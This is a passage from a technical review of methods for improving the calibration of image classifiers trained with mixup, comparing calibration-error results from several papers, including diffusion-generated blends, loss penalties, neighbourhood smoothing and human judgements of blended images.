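Overconfidence is severe on partly labelled data. On CIFAR-100, the FixMatch method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence exceeded 90%. With 25 labels per class, *CalibrateMix* reduced the ECE from 21.2% to 12.7%, but mixing random images already reduced it to 14.8%. When both forms of mixing were combined with another method, FlexMatch, random pairs had the lower ECE, 26.7% against 28.2%. The evidence for choosing dissimilar partners is also weak. On CIFAR-100, the choice reduced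 the ECE only from 23.3% to 23.1%. It made a larger difference on STL-10, but the results without it varied a lot between runs. The paper gives no ECE after temperature scaling, so it's unclear whether the method improves more than the overall level of confidence.

### More realistic blends

Luo and colleagues replace the overlay with an image that could pass for a photograph. They use a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step, guided by a class label. Starting from the same noise each time and gradually changing the label from "cat" to "dog" produces a series of complete animals that look more and more like dogs.

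The share of "dog" in the label turns out to be a poor guide to how dog-like the picture is, because the appearance can change abruptly. Luo and colleagues therefore estimate each label from the finished image. They use CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, to compute features for the image and for a typical member of each class. If λ_E measures how far the image lies along the line from one class to the other, the label for the first class is

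λ = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(λ_E − ½)))

The parameter s is tuned for each dataset and set to 4 for CIFAR-10, so an image three quarters of the way towards "cat" gets a label of 0.73. Training uses cross-entropy on the real images, which keep their hard labels, and squared error on the generated ones.

With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the method's ECE was 1.3%, compared with 8.7% for mixup. Without the new labels it was 5.2%, and with hard labels on the generated images it was 10.8%. Temperature scaling left the 1.3% unchanged, since the best temperature was already 1, but reduced mixup's ECE to 2.1%, closing most of the gap between the two. On CIFAR-10, Luo and colleagues report the same ECE for a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-101, 0.54% both before and after scaling, which may be a copying error.

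The method also needs a generative model for the dataset and about 160,000 generated images for each CIFAR dataset. With the total number of training images limited to that of ordinary training, the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 still reached an ECE of 0.91% before scaling and 0.41% after.

### Adding a penalty to the loss

Maroñas and colleagues leave mixup unchanged and add a penalty that compares confidence with accuracy. In its simplest form, the penalty is the squared difference between average confidence and average accuracy over a batch. It barely helped networks trained without mixup, because they classify nearly every training image correctly and the penalty therefore pushes confidence towards 1, as cross-entropy already does. Mixup networks can be underconfident on the original training images, in which case the penalty raises their confidence.

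The penalty reduced the ECE of the mixup networks from 18.1% to 2.8% on Cars and from 14.2% to 5.0% on Birds, though ordinary training without mixup still gave a lower ECE on both. The penalty also raised accuracy on Cars from 86.7% to 89.6%.

*Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* aims to train a classifier that does well on every distribution within a certain distance of the training data. An exact solution is impractical, so the method approximates it with a penalty on how fast the loss changes with the input. For an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with α = 1, the penalty reduced the ECE from 14.7% to 6.0% on ordinary images and from 12.6% to 7.5% on corrupted ones.

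Lowering α to 0.2 without the penalty improved calibration on ordinary images more than the penalty did, giving an ECE of 2.5%, but accuracy on corrupted images was about 2 points lower than with α = 1. The strength of the penalty mattered surprisingly little. In a separate set of runs, making it 50 times as strong left the ECE on ordinary images between 5.8% and 7.5%, with no clear trend. The paper's theory concerns generalisation error, so it doesn't explain why even a tiny penalty should halve the ECE. All the results come from a single random seed, and the tables don't include temperature scaling.

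Partway through training, Horowitz and Gal's neighbourhood smoothing finds each training image's ten nearest neighbours by their features. From then on, it penalises differences between the probabilities the network gives to an image and to its neighbours. Like vicinal risk minimisation, this ties predictions to a neighbourhood, but the neighbours are real training examples, and the method doesn't need mixed images or soft labels.

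Horowitz and Gal also work out when such averaging can help. Suppose two neighbouring predictions are right with probability 0.8 and 0.7, and the network's confidences are 0.95 and 0.65. Averaging gives 0.80 for both, and the sum of squared errors falls from 0.025 to 0.010. If the confidences are 0.9 and 0.8, both are too high by 0.1, and averaging raises the sum from 0.020 to 0.025. Averaging reduces errors that differ between neighbours, while temperature scaling reduces errors that all predictions share, so the two should work well together.

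After temperature scaling, neighbourhood smoothing had the lowest cross-entropy of eight training methods in seven of eight tests on images and tabular data. On CIFAR-100 with a wide ResNet, its cross-entropy was 0.761, compared with 0.807 for ordinary training. The gains on text were much smaller. Mixup wasn't among the eight methods, so the comparison doesn't show whether neighbourhood smoothing is better than mixup.

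### What people see in a mixed image

If 70% of a blended image comes from a cat photo, ordinary mixup labels it "0.7 cat", but that doesn't mean 70% of people would call it a cat. In *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, Collins and colleagues (2023) asked 159 people to judge mixed images and found that the participants' judgements did not consistently match the mixed labels.

If nine in ten people would call such a blend a cat, a network that reproduced mixup's label perfectly would be underconfident by 0.2 on it. This underconfidence can carry over to the ordinary photographs on which classifiers are tested, because a network's output changes gradually with its input. A target that is too soft for a blend that is 95% cat can therefore also lower confidence on unblended photographs of cats.

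Human judgements could replace the linear labels, but collecting them for every blend would be expensive, because mixup creates new blends at each training step. Luo and colleagues use CLIP to produce labels automatically, though for generated images of animals instead of overlays. The repair by Wang and colleagues compares the recovered outputs with the labels of the original photographs, so nobody has to decide what a blend shows.
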